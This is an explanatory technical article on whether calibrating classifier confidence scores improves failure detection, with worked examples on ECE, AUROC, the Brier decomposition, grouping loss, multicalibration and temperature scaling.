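# Does calibration improve model trustworthiness? The evidence on calibration methods and failure detection

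## What are calibration and failure detection, and why were they expected to go together?

A machine-learning classifier usually gives each prediction a confidence score, which is meant to express how likely the prediction is to be right. Calibration is how closely these scores match the classifier's actual accuracy. Among predictions with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. Failure detection uses the same scores to tell wrong predictions from right ones, so that a person or a second system can catch the mistakes. Both seem to be about whether confidence scores indicate when a model is wrong, and for years researchers justified work on calibration by citing the need for failure detection.

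### From an image to a confidence score

Take a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and toads. A photograph goes in, and the last layer produces one raw number per class. These are the logits: say 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for toad. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

softmax(zₖ) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

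Here that gives 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for toad. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, cat, and that probability, 0.66, is its confidence score. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) defines a confidence score more broadly, as any function meant to separate a classifier's failures from its successes.

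This arithmetic does not guarantee that a confidence of 0.66 means a 66% chance of being right. The outputs look like probabilities because they are positive and add up to one, but their size depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling all three logits keeps the classes in the same order but raises the confidence in "cat" from 0.66 to 0.86. We need labelled data to check whether either number matches how often the model is right at that confidence.

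### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier has perfect calibration, for its top prediction, if

P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

The standard analogy is a weather forecaster: of the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain, about 70% should turn out wet. The condition concerns groups. It pools all inputs that received the score p and compares their average accuracy with p, so it puts no constraint on any single photograph in the pool. (Stricter definitions ask for the probabilities of all the classes to match, and not only the top one. The top-class version is the one that matters for errors.)

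Since confidence varies continuously, hardly any two predictions share exactly the same p, and researchers sort predictions into bins instead. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions from a cat-dog-toad classifier. Six are right, with confidences 0.85, 0.83, 0.78, 0.70, 0.64 and 0.58, and three are wrong, with confidences 0.92, 0.63 and 0.51. With five bins of equal width, the lowest two stay empty and the others come out like this:

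| Confidence bin | Predictions | Correct | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the gaps, weighted by the share of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

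where Bₘ is the m-th bin, |Bₘ| the number of predictions in it and n the total. For the table this is (2 × 0.045 + 4 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.2) / 9, or about 0.104. Perfect calibration would give 0. The top bin is overconfident, meaning that its average confidence exceeds its accuracy, and the middle bin is slightly underconfident; the absolute value counts both against the model. (The result also shifts with the number and placement of the bins, a known weakness of ECE.)

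### Failure detection and abstaining

Failure detection depends on the order of the confidence scores, not on their absolute size. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the ideal case, in which every wrong prediction has lower confidence than every right one, so some threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Researchers also call the task failure prediction or misclassification detection, and the property it requires of a score is discrimination.

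Selective classification puts the order to work. The system answers when confidence passes a threshold and abstains otherwise, perhaps by handing the case to a person. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, write this as a pair (f, g), in which f is the classifier and g(x) equals 1 if the system answers on input x and 0 if it abstains. Two quantities then describe its performance:

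coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[error(x) · g(x)] / coverage

Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

With no threshold, coverage on the nine predictions is 9/9 and the selective risk is 3/9, or 0.33. A threshold just above 0.51 removes one error, leaving eight answers and a risk of 0.25. A threshold just above 0.63 leaves six answers, one of them wrong, for a risk of 0.17. Raising the threshold further increases the risk, because the remaining error is a dog that the classifier labels a toad with confidence 0.92. At 0.80 the risk is back to 0.33, and at 0.90 the only answer left is wrong, so the risk is 1. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold.

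Real curves tend to look better than this toy one. For a network on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, Geifman and colleagues measured a risk of about 0.29 at full coverage and about 0.06 when the network answered only the half of the 10,000 images it was most confident about. A perfect ranking would have reached zero risk at a coverage of 0.71, because 71% of the predictions were correct.

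Two summary numbers recur in this literature:

- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is here the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. In the toy example 11 of the 18 right-wrong pairs are in the proper order, so it is 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- **AURC**, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the selective risk averaged over all thresholds, and lower is better. The toy example scores 0.37, against 0.08 for the same nine predictions in the best possible order.

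The AURC of 0.37 is higher than the error rate of 0.33, even though the AUROC is better than chance. One error at the very top of the ranking is still accepted at every threshold, which raises AURC a lot. Unlike AUROC, AURC also depends on how many errors the classifier makes.

Two older measures score the whole set of class probabilities. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log of the probability that the model gave to the true class. If the photograph with cat at 0.66 does show a cat, it contributes 0.42 (in natural logarithms); if it shows a toad, it contributes 2.32. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the class probabilities and the truth (1 for the true class and 0 for the rest), then averages over inputs. The same photograph contributes 0.18 if the animal is a cat and 1.31 if it is a toad. Both scores are best, on average, when the model's probabilities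 match the true ones, but as Jaeger and colleagues note, both respond to calibration and ranking together. A drop in NLL can therefore come from an improvement in either, which made it easier to conflate the two.

### How the two goals became one

The first and simplest error detector was the largest softmax probability, used without correction. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested how well it separated right from wrong predictions on test data. Their image results covered CIFAR-100, the ten-class CIFAR-10, and MNIST (handwritten digits).

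| Dataset | Test error | AUROC | Mean confidence on wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |

The last two columns show that a confidence score can be poorly scaled and still rank predictions well. Wrong predictions on digits had an average confidence of 86%, far too high as a probability of being right, and a digit classifier given random noise reported 91%. Yet on the same digits, a correct prediction had higher confidence than a wrong one 97 times in 100. Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose paper established this baseline, concluded that the softmax probability is misleading in isolation but that comparing it across inputs still detects errors. Their networks are now old, but the baseline remains competitive. When Jaeger and colleagues compared it with a range of more elaborate scores across many datasets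 and kinds of distribution shift (differences between the training data and the data in use), it performed best overall.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) appeared a few months later and made calibration a mainstream concern in deep learning. Work from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems, but the 2017 paper showed that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a small five-layer network designed in the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet was far more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. ECE was between 4% and 10% on most of the image and text datasets tested.

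They offered an explanation based on correlation, not proven cause. Training minimises NLL, and once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the training NLL by pushing the winning probabilities closer to 1. On test images, the NLL then gets worse while the error rate keeps improving. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test NLL deteriorated, so the network became more accurate but less well calibrated. As a remedy, they recommended temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number fitted on held-out data.

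They gave two examples of why calibration matters. A self-driving car whose detection network cannot confidently tell whether there is an obstacle should rely more on its other sensors, and a diagnostic system with low confidence should pass the patient to a doctor. Both are good examples of selective classification, but the paper's next sentence asks for calibrated confidence, with only the word "Specifically" to connect the two goals. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* criticizes this passage and finds the same step in later papers. One of them, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, introduces calibration with the example of sending low-confidence medical images to a physician. Zhu and colleagues also use the car and doctor examples, and they test what they call the "common wisdom" that calibrated confidence should help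 to find errors.

It was reasonable to expect calibration and failure detection to go together. A score equal to each photograph's own chance of being classified correctly would be calibrated, and it would also rank predictions as well as any score could. Someone who sees calibration as progress towards that ideal will expect it to improve failure detection too. But calibration only requires that scores match accuracy on average over groups of predictions.

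The word "overconfident" added to the confusion because it has two meanings. In ordinary speech, a person is overconfident when they are sure of something in a particular case and turn out to be wrong, but in the calibration literature, a model is overconfident when its average confidence exceeds its accuracy. "Fixing overconfidence" therefore sounds like lowering the model's confidence in its mistakes, though lowering its confidence in every prediction alike would fix overconfidence in the technical sense.

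What people measured also changed. According to ICLR Blogposts, calibration research around the 2000s dealt mostly with two-class models, for which everyone reported accuracy or AUROC, so poor separation between the classes would have been visible. Deep learning moved to problems with many classes and redefined the event to calibrate as "this prediction is correct". Classifier accuracy became the main reported metric, and researchers no longer routinely reported how well confidence ranked the classifier's errors. Selective classification continued as a separate line of research with its own metrics, and some researchers in that field had always distinguished ranking from calibration. Geifman and colleagues, for example, proposed in 2018 to treat them as two tasks, and worked on ranking.

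Not all modern networks are overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested recent image classifiers on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of a thousand object categories, and found them underconfident on ordinary test images. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated (0.038). *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from images and found them overconfident wherever the data allowed a check, although in every case their confidence correctly ranked the errors within an image. Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident depends on the model and the task, which is one more reason not to use the direction of miscalibration to judge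 how well an error detector works.

### Three meanings of "trustworthy"

A claim that calibration makes a model more trustworthy could be an answer to any of three questions.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence scores are right on average. A hospital can then add up the scores on next month's scans to estimate how many the classifier will get right, before anyone has labelled them. For the nine animals above, the scores add up to 6.44, and the classifier got six right.

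Failure detection depends on whether a model's errors get lower confidence scores than its correct predictions. The doctor and second-sensor examples both require this. AUROC and the risk-coverage curve measure how well the scores do this.

Predicted probabilities can be judged by whether they support good decisions, given the costs involved. ICLR Blogposts use the example of a bank that refuses loans above some predicted probability of default. If the probabilities are calibrated, the bank can calculate the break-even point from the terms of the loan, without waiting to see who defaults. Its profit at that point depends on how well the scores separate borrowers who default from those who repay. If the scores don't separate them at all, the bank gets an accurate forecast that lending will be unprofitable.

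## Can a perfectly calibrated score fail to tell right answers from wrong ones?

Yes, it can fail completely. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of its predictions right and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.80. It is perfectly calibrated, but since all the scores are the same, they can't be used to identify the wrong predictions.

According to ICLR Blogposts, papers from around the 1980s already warned about a forecaster who announces the same long-run chance of rain every day. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) makes the same point about any predictor that always outputs the average outcome. A constant score is an extreme case. Most calibrated scores carry some information about errors, but calibration does not measure how much.

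### Three scores for the same 1,000 predictions

A classifier makes 1,000 predictions and gets 800 right. Here are three ways to attach confidence scores to them:

- Score 1 gives 0.80 to every prediction.
- Score 2 gives 0.95 to one half, in which 475 of 500 predictions (95%) are right, and 0.65 to the other half, in which 325 of 500 (65%) are right.
- Score 3 keeps the same two halves but relabels them 0.99 and 0.90.

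| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.145 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.734 | 0.734 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.1375 | 0.170 |
| Accuracy at 50% coverage | 80% | 95% | 95% |

Score 2 gives 800 × 200 = 160,000 pairs of a right and a wrong prediction. The right prediction scores higher in 83,125 of them, and the two tie in 68,750 because they fall in the same half. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, so the AUROC is (83,125 + 34,375) / 160,000, or 0.734. Score 3 has the same halves in the same order, so its AUROC is the same.

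If a system can answer only half the cases, choosing them by Score 2 or Score 3 gives 95% accuracy. Score 1 is constant, so it can't separate the cases, and choosing half at random gives 80%. ECE doesn't reflect this difference, since it is zero for both Score 1 and Score 2. The Brier score can mislead too, since Score 3 has the worst value of the three but detects errors exactly as well as Score 2.

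The drawback of Score 3 is that its values can't be read directly as accuracies, as those of Score 2 can. Someone who set a threshold of 0.90 in the hope of 90% accuracy would accept all 1,000 predictions and get 80%. Finding a good threshold for Score 3 requires labelled data.

### Splitting the Brier score in two

The table uses the Brier score for a yes-or-no event, here whether a prediction is right, rather than the multi-class version. It is the average of (s − y)², where s is the prediction's confidence and y is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong.

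Let a(s) = P(correct | s), the actual accuracy among predictions with score s. We can write each difference as

s − y = (s − a(s)) + (a(s) − y)

and square it. This gives two squares and a cross term, 2(s − a(s))(a(s) − y). Among predictions with the same score, the first bracket of the cross term is a constant and the second averages to zero, because a(s) is the average of y in that group. So the cross term drops out. The average of (a(s) − y)² within the group is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, a(s)(1 − a(s)). What remains is

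E[(s − y)²] = E[(s − a(s))²] + E[a(s)(1 − a(s))]

The first term on the right, the calibration term, is zero when every score matches the accuracy of its group. The second, the refinement term, is small when the score sorts predictions into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Fisch and colleagues call the refinement term "sharpness" and credit the decomposition to Murphy (1973) and to DeGroot and Fienberg (1983).

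| | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Score 2 | 0 | 0.1375 | 0.1375 |
| Score 3 | 0.032 | 0.1375 | 0.170 |

Score 3 differs from Score 2 only in the calibration term. Any one-to-one relabelling, meaning one that gives each distinct score its own new value, can change only that term. Predictions that shared a score still share one afterwards, so the groups and their accuracies stay the same, and the refinement term depends only on these. Refinement can change only if predictions move between groups, or if groups merge or split. Merging the two halves of Score 2 produces Score 1 and worsens refinement by 0.0225, the variance of the accuracy between the halves (0.15²).

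Any one-to-one relabelling of the scores leaves refinement unchanged, but it preserves the ranking only if it also keeps the scores in the same order. Suppose we swap the labels of Score 2, so that the good half gets 0.65 and the bad half 0.95. The refinement term stays at 0.1375, but the AUROC falls to 0.266 because the order is now reversed.

When a score is perfectly calibrated, each value equals the accuracy of the group of answers that receive it, so a group with a higher score also has a higher accuracy. A perfectly calibrated score therefore never ranks answers worse than chance, and it ranks them at chance only when it is constant. This guarantee is weak because it ensures an AUROC of at least 0.5 but doesn't determine how far above 0.5 a given score will be.

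### The score that ranks best

Calibration and good ranking do coincide for one score, q(x) = P(correct | x), the probability that the classifier is right on the particular input x. Matching q(x) is a much stricter requirement than matching a(s), which averages over every input that receives the score s.

No order has a higher expected AUROC than ranking inputs by q. For example, if two inputs have q = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the chance that the classifier gets the first right and the second wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The chance of the reverse is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. If exactly one prediction is wrong, it is six times as likely to be the second, so the first input should have the higher score. In general, the two chances differ by q(x₁) − q(x₂), so the input with the larger q should always score higher.

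The same order is best for abstaining. To answer a fixed share of inputs with the highest expected accuracy, a system should accept those with the largest q first. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this rule as their reference point and define ranking error as the accuracy a system loses, at a given coverage, by accepting inputs in any other order. (It is one part of a larger gap between real and ideal selective classifiers.)

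Ranking by q is the best possible for that classifier, but a different classifier makes different mistakes and has a different q. Only the order matters, so any strictly increasing function of q ranks equally well, whether or not it is calibrated (ICLR Blogposts).

A perfectly calibrated score, though, ranks inputs as well as possible exactly when it equals q, or P(correct | x), for essentially every input. Any other calibrated score leaves some detectable errors undetected. If two inputs with different q have the same score, they tie, and some of the available ranking is lost. An optimal score must therefore give the same value only to inputs with the same q. The average accuracy of each group of tied inputs is then q, and because the score is calibrated, it must equal that average.

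Nobody can check this condition directly, because a test set contains each photograph once, with one label, and the classifier is either right or wrong about it. Measuring q would require many outcomes for the same input, which an ICLR Blogposts article compares to replaying the same day many times to see how often it rains. The condition can also be very hard to meet. When photographs leave no doubt about what they show, q is 1 or 0 for each one, and the best possible ranking separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, which no practical confidence score does.

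### Grouping loss

The distance between average calibration and this ideal is called grouping loss. In the lower half of Score 2, 500 photographs share a confidence of 0.65. Suppose 250 of them are sharp and the classifier gets 90% of those right, while the other 250 are blurred and it gets 40% right. The average is still 65%, so the score is perfectly calibrated, but it is too low for the sharp photographs and too high for the blurred ones.

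With q in hand, the refinement term splits again:

E[a(s)(1 − a(s))] = E[(a(s) − q(x))²] + E[q(x)(1 − q(x))]

The first part is the grouping loss, which for the Brier score is the variance of q among inputs that share a score. The second part is the irreducible loss, which would remain even if we knew q exactly. If only blur matters in the lower half, and nothing further distinguishes the photographs in the upper half, the refinement of Score 2 consists of 0.031 of grouping loss and 0.106 of irreducible loss.

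A score that used blur, assigning 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 to the three groups, would raise the AUROC from 0.734 to 0.832. At 50% coverage, accuracy would be the same because both scores select the same 500 photographs. At 75% coverage, Score 2 gives 85% accuracy because the remaining places are filled at random from the lower half, while the better score gives 93% because they go to the sharp photographs. Grouping loss shows that a better ranking exists, but how much accuracy a system loses by not using that ranking depends on where its threshold is set.

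Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give a more extreme example. Their two-class predictor outputs only 0.2 or 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated and has the best possible accuracy, yet its output differs from the true probability at every input. This is possible because the true probabilities vary around each score without crossing the decision threshold. They also found statements in well-regarded texts, including Kuhn and Johnson's *Applied Predictive Modeling*, that treat calibrated scores as true probabilities.

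Since q is unknown, grouping loss is hard to measure, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a way to put a lower bound on it. They group inputs with similar confidence into bins, then fit a small decision tree that divides each bin into regions using the features from the network's second-to-last layer. On separate data, they compare the network's accuracy across regions. If the network is right 80% of the time in one region and 60% in another, both at a confidence of 0.70, the score doesn't reflect a real difference in accuracy. The raw comparison overstates grouping loss because small regions differ by luck and because a bin mixes slightly different scores, whose accuracies would differ anyway. The method subtracts an estimate of both effects.

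They applied it to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 unusual renditions of the same kinds of object, such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss. The clearest example is ConvNeXt Tiny. After post-hoc recalibration, its confidence matched its accuracy on average, but it was still strongly overconfident in one region of its feature space and underconfident in another. Recalibration did not change the grouping loss. Accuracy did not predict grouping loss well. A Vision Transformer with slightly better accuracy than ConvNeXt had less of it.

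On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the same method found little or no grouping loss. The pattern was similar for BART, a language model fine-tuned to recognise five topics in questions from Yahoo Answers. It had no measurable grouping loss on those topics but a clear one on five topics it had not seen. Average calibration may therefore be a better guide on familiar data than the constructed examples suggest, and a poor one under distribution shift. The evidence for the claim about distribution shift is firmer, because the method gives only a lower bound on grouping loss. A bound near zero can mean that there is no grouping loss, but it can also mean that the tree split the inputs along the wrong features.

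### From a few groups to very many

If blurred photographs are the problem, the obvious remedy is to require calibration separately for blurred and sharp photographs. Calibration within groups means that P(correct | s, group) = s for each group on a list. Score 2 fails this test, and fixing it means splitting the 0.65 into 0.90 and 0.40, which also improves the ranking.

But the remedy works only for the listed groups, and only if the classifier's accuracy differs between them. Suppose the list contains two types of camera and the classifier is 80% accurate on both. The constant Score 1 then passes the test for each camera but still can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

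Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends the requirement to a very large family of overlapping groups: every group that a given class of computations can pick out. Formally, we choose a family of test functions w, each of which assigns a weight between −1 and 1 to an input and its score, and measure

multicalibration error = max over w of |E[(y − s(x)) · w(x, s(x))]|

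A test function selects a group of predictions so that we can measure whether their scores are too high or too low. For Score 2, let w be 1 for blurred photographs with score 0.65 and 0 for everything else. These photographs make up a quarter of all predictions, and their accuracy is 0.25 below their score, so this test alone gives an error of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

How strict multicalibration is depends on what information w uses. If w depends only on the score, multicalibration is the same as ordinary calibration. If w also depends on the input, it can detect when inputs with the same score have different chances of being right. If the family contained every possible function of the input, the error could be zero only when s(x) = q(x) everywhere, which is the condition for the best ranking. Multicalibration therefore covers the range between average calibration and this ideal. Real families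 fall between the two because a finite data set can't support a check on every possible group.

### Can another model predict the first model's losses?

A more practical way to test whether a confidence score leaves something out is to train a second model to predict the first model's errors and see whether it does better than the first model's own confidence. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) proved in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that this is nearly equivalent to testing whether the first model is multicalibrated.

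In this setting, a predictor outputs a probability p for a yes-or-no label y. With squared loss, its loss on one input is (y − p)². If p were the true probability, the expected loss would be p(1 − p), so this value serves as the predictor's forecast of its own loss. At p = 0.65, the forecast is 0.2275. A second model, the loss predictor, takes the input and p and outputs its own forecast of that loss. Its advantage is how much lower its mean squared error is than that of the predictor's forecast.

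The connection to calibration comes from one line of algebra:

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p)

The left side is the error in the predictor's forecast of its own loss. The right side is y − p, the quantity that every calibration test averages, times a factor that depends only on p. A loss predictor can have an advantage only if it picks up a pattern in this error, and a pattern in y − p is a failure of multicalibration. Gollakota and colleagues turn this into bounds in both directions:

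½ × (largest advantage) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage)

The test functions here come from the loss predictors. Each is the difference between the rival forecast and the predictor's own, multiplied by 1 − 2p. The right-hand side allows a slightly larger family of loss predictors, which can also blend the two forecasts. So an advantage of 0.02 guarantees a multicalibration error of at least 0.01, and an error of 0.1 guarantees that some loss predictor has an advantage of at least 0.01.

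Because of the factor 1 − 2p, predicting a loss accurately does not prove calibration at scores near 0.5. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 has a squared loss of exactly 0.25 whatever the label is, so its forecast of its own loss is always correct, even if the label is "yes" 90% of the time and the predictor is badly calibrated.

For failure detection, the relevant loss is simpler because it is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one. A confidence score s forecasts a loss of 1 − s, its error is s − y, and the awkward factor disappears. In the running example, Score 2 forecasts an error rate of 0.35 for all the photographs in its lower half, while a second model that takes blur into account forecasts 0.10 or 0.60. The second model's advantage is 0.031, which equals the grouping loss, because for any calibrated score the grouping loss is the advantage of the best possible loss predictor.

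Rabanser and Papernot apply the result to abstention and conclude that a model is close to the ideal ranking when no second model identifies its mistakes better than its own confidence does. That holds only if the second model is powerful enough. Score 1 cannot rank answers at all, but because it is calibrated, a second model that sees only the score cannot improve on its forecast. A failed attempt to beat the confidence score therefore rules out only the patterns that the second model could have learned.

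Gollakota and colleagues tested the theory on two standard tabular data sets, on credit card defaults and bank marketing. They trained six kinds of predictor, from Naive Bayes to small neural networks, and measured multicalibration error as the worst calibration error over 13 or 15 subgroups defined by features such as occupation, education and gender. They then tested whether four kinds of loss predictor could estimate each predictor's loss better than its own forecast did. The loss predictors' advantage grew with the worst subgroup's calibration error, consistent with the theorem. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall, the advantage was negligible even within subgroups.

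The experiment's results agree with the theory but don't isolate the effect of subgroup miscalibration. The predictors that a second model outperformed (decision trees, support vector machines and Naive Bayes) were also poorly calibrated overall, so the second model may have done better largely by correcting that. A better test would use predictors that, like Score 2, are calibrated on average but miscalibrated in subgroups.

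The theorem also applies to networks with a second output that predicts the loss from the network's internal features. If that output clearly beats the network's own forecast of its loss, the main output fails to use information available inside the network, and the multicalibration failure shows where to correct it. Other error detectors, however, use information the network never had. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a model that screens X-rays from several hospitals. A hospital that adds the patient's history or a doctor's observations may be able to predict the model's mistakes even if the model is multicalibrated with respect to everything in the image.

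## Does rescaling the scores of a trained model help it find its errors?

Rescaling a trained model's scores usually doesn't help much in finding its errors. Post-hoc recalibration uses held-out labelled data to adjust a classifier's confidence scores without changing its weights. If the adjustment keeps all the scores in the same order, AUROC and the risk-coverage curve can't change, however much ECE improves. Some popular methods do change the order, mostly as a side effect, and the effect is large for certain ImageNet classifiers.

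### Isotonic regression and histogram binning

Both of these methods replace a confidence score with the classifier's accuracy at similar scores on the held-out data. Histogram binning divides the range of scores into fixed bins and gives every prediction in a bin that bin's accuracy. Isotonic regression fits its bins to the data. It sorts the held-out predictions by confidence and finds the step function that best fits the outcomes without ever decreasing. Where accuracy falls as confidence rises, it merges the neighbouring predictions and gives them their average accuracy.

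The table shows both methods fitted and applied to the nine cat, dog and toad predictions from the start, with the same five bins.

| Original confidence | Outcome | Isotonic regression | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | wrong | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 0.85 | right | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 0.83 | right | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 0.78 | right | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | right | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 0.64 | right | 0.83 | 0.75 |
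| 0.63 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.58 | right | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | wrong | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Both methods reduce ECE on these predictions from 0.104 to zero. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of a pair, but it creates ties, and six predictions now share a score of 0.83. Binning creates ties and also reverses pairs. The top bin had an accuracy of 0.67 and the bin below it 0.75, so a prediction with an original confidence of 0.70 now ranks above one with 0.85.

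The AUROC under binning stays at 0.61, because the improvements and the losses happen to cancel. Under isotonic regression it rises to 0.78. Most of that rise comes from the confident mistake at 0.92, which used to rank above all six right answers and now ties with five of them. Isotonic regression can never lower the AUROC on its own fitting data, since it merges only predictions whose order there was no better than chance. New data carry no such guarantee. If new photographs with a confidence of 0.92 are right more often than those with 0.64, the tie throws that information away. (With thousands of held-out predictions the steps are finer, so the loss should be small.)

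Rabanser and Papernot state that isotonic regression and histogram binning both preserve the order of the scores, so a system accepts the same inputs at any coverage as it did before. They later advise against histogram binning because it destroys the order within each bin. The advice is sound, but the general claim is too strong. The accepted inputs are certain to stay the same only if the map is strictly increasing, which keeps different scores different. Isotonic regression guarantees only that the map never decreases, and ordinary histogram binning doesn't guarantee even that. In the table, a system that answers three of the nine would originally have picked those at 0.92, 0.85 and 0.83. After isotonic regression, it has to choose three of six tied predictions using something other than the score.

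A smooth, strictly increasing curve avoids the problem. Platt scaling fits such a curve, a logistic one, when it is applied to the top-class confidence with a positive slope. It can improve calibration, but it doesn't change how well the scores detect errors.

### Temperature scaling with two classes and with more

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number T. Values above 1 lower every confidence, and values below 1 raise every confidence. The order of the classes within one input never changes, so the predictions and the accuracy stay the same. It may seem to follow that the order of different inputs can't change either, and with two classes that is true. If Δ is the gap between the two logits, the confidence is

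s = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

Whatever T is, a larger gap gives a higher confidence, so inputs always rank by their gap. With more than two classes, the winning class has several rivals, each with its own gap Δⱼ:

s = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−Δⱼ/T))

The confidence now depends on all the gaps together, and T controls how much the distant rivals count relative to the closest one. Two inputs with three classes each are enough to show a change of order:

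| Input | Logits | Gaps to the winner | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, −10 | 1 and 13 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| B | 3, 1, 1 | 2 and 2 | 0.787 | 0.576 |

Input A has one close rival class and one distant one, while input B has two at a moderate distance. A smaller sum over rivals means higher confidence. At T = 1 the sum is 0.368 for A and 0.271 for B, so the model is more confident on B. At T = 2 the two moderate rivals gain more weight than the close one, and the sums become 0.608 for A and 0.736 for B, so the model is more confident on A. The ranking reverses at a temperature of about 1.44. A system that could answer only one of the two inputs would answer B before the rescaling and A after it.

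*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) shows that at very low temperatures, the ranking of predictions by confidence approaches a ranking by the gap between the two largest logits, so only the closest rival class counts. At very high temperatures, it approaches a ranking by how far the largest logit is above the average of all logits, so remote classes count as much as close ones.

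Rabanser and Papernot give a similar example but argue that such swaps need finely tuned logits and affect a vanishingly small subset of inputs, because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That premise is correct, but two inputs change places whenever the temperature at which their confidences cross lies between 1 and the fitted temperature. There is no algebraic reason for such pairs to be rare, so their number has to be measured.

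### Conflicting tests of temperature scaling

Zhu and colleagues found that temperature scaling made failure detection slightly worse when they fitted the temperature on validation data. The gain was negligible even when they fitted it on the test set, which no real user could do, so a small or unrepresentative validation set can't explain the lack of improvement.

In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) reported nearly the opposite for a large collection of public ImageNet models. They write that temperature scaling "consistently and greatly improves AUROC", although their summary of findings says only that it improves ranking "for the most part". Cattelan and Silva interpret the same results as showing that ranking improved for some models and got worse for others.

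Cattelan and Silva also ran their own test on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They used 5,000 images to fit T and 45,000 to measure the result, and repeated this for ten random splits. Their measure is normalised AURC, which is 0 for a perfect order and 1 for a random one, so lower is better. They fitted T in two ways. The usual way minimises negative log-likelihood (NLL), as Guo and colleagues proposed for calibration, and the alternative minimises AURC directly. Six of their models show the range of results:

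| Model | Accuracy | Plain softmax | T fitted on NLL | T fitted on AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 85.6% | 0.440 | 0.351 | 0.196 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 81.6% | 0.359 | 0.229 | 0.186 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 82.5% | 0.288 | 0.221 | 0.182 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 0.223 | 0.225 | 0.223 |

With T fitted on NLL, the first three models improve by 0.07 to 0.13, and the other three get worse by about 0.003 or less. Cattelan and Silva consider differences below 0.003 too small to see on a risk-coverage curve. Both descriptions of the ImageNet results can therefore be fair, since temperature scaling can help a lot and tends to do very little harm when it doesn't help.

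The same data show that swaps are not always rare. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, AUROC rose from 0.773 to 0.811 with the usual temperature and to 0.861 with the one fitted on AURC. For AUROC to rise from 0.773 to 0.861, at least 8.7% of all pairs of a right and a wrong prediction must have changed places. For VGG16, AUROC stayed at 0.866 to three decimals with the temperature fitted on AURC.

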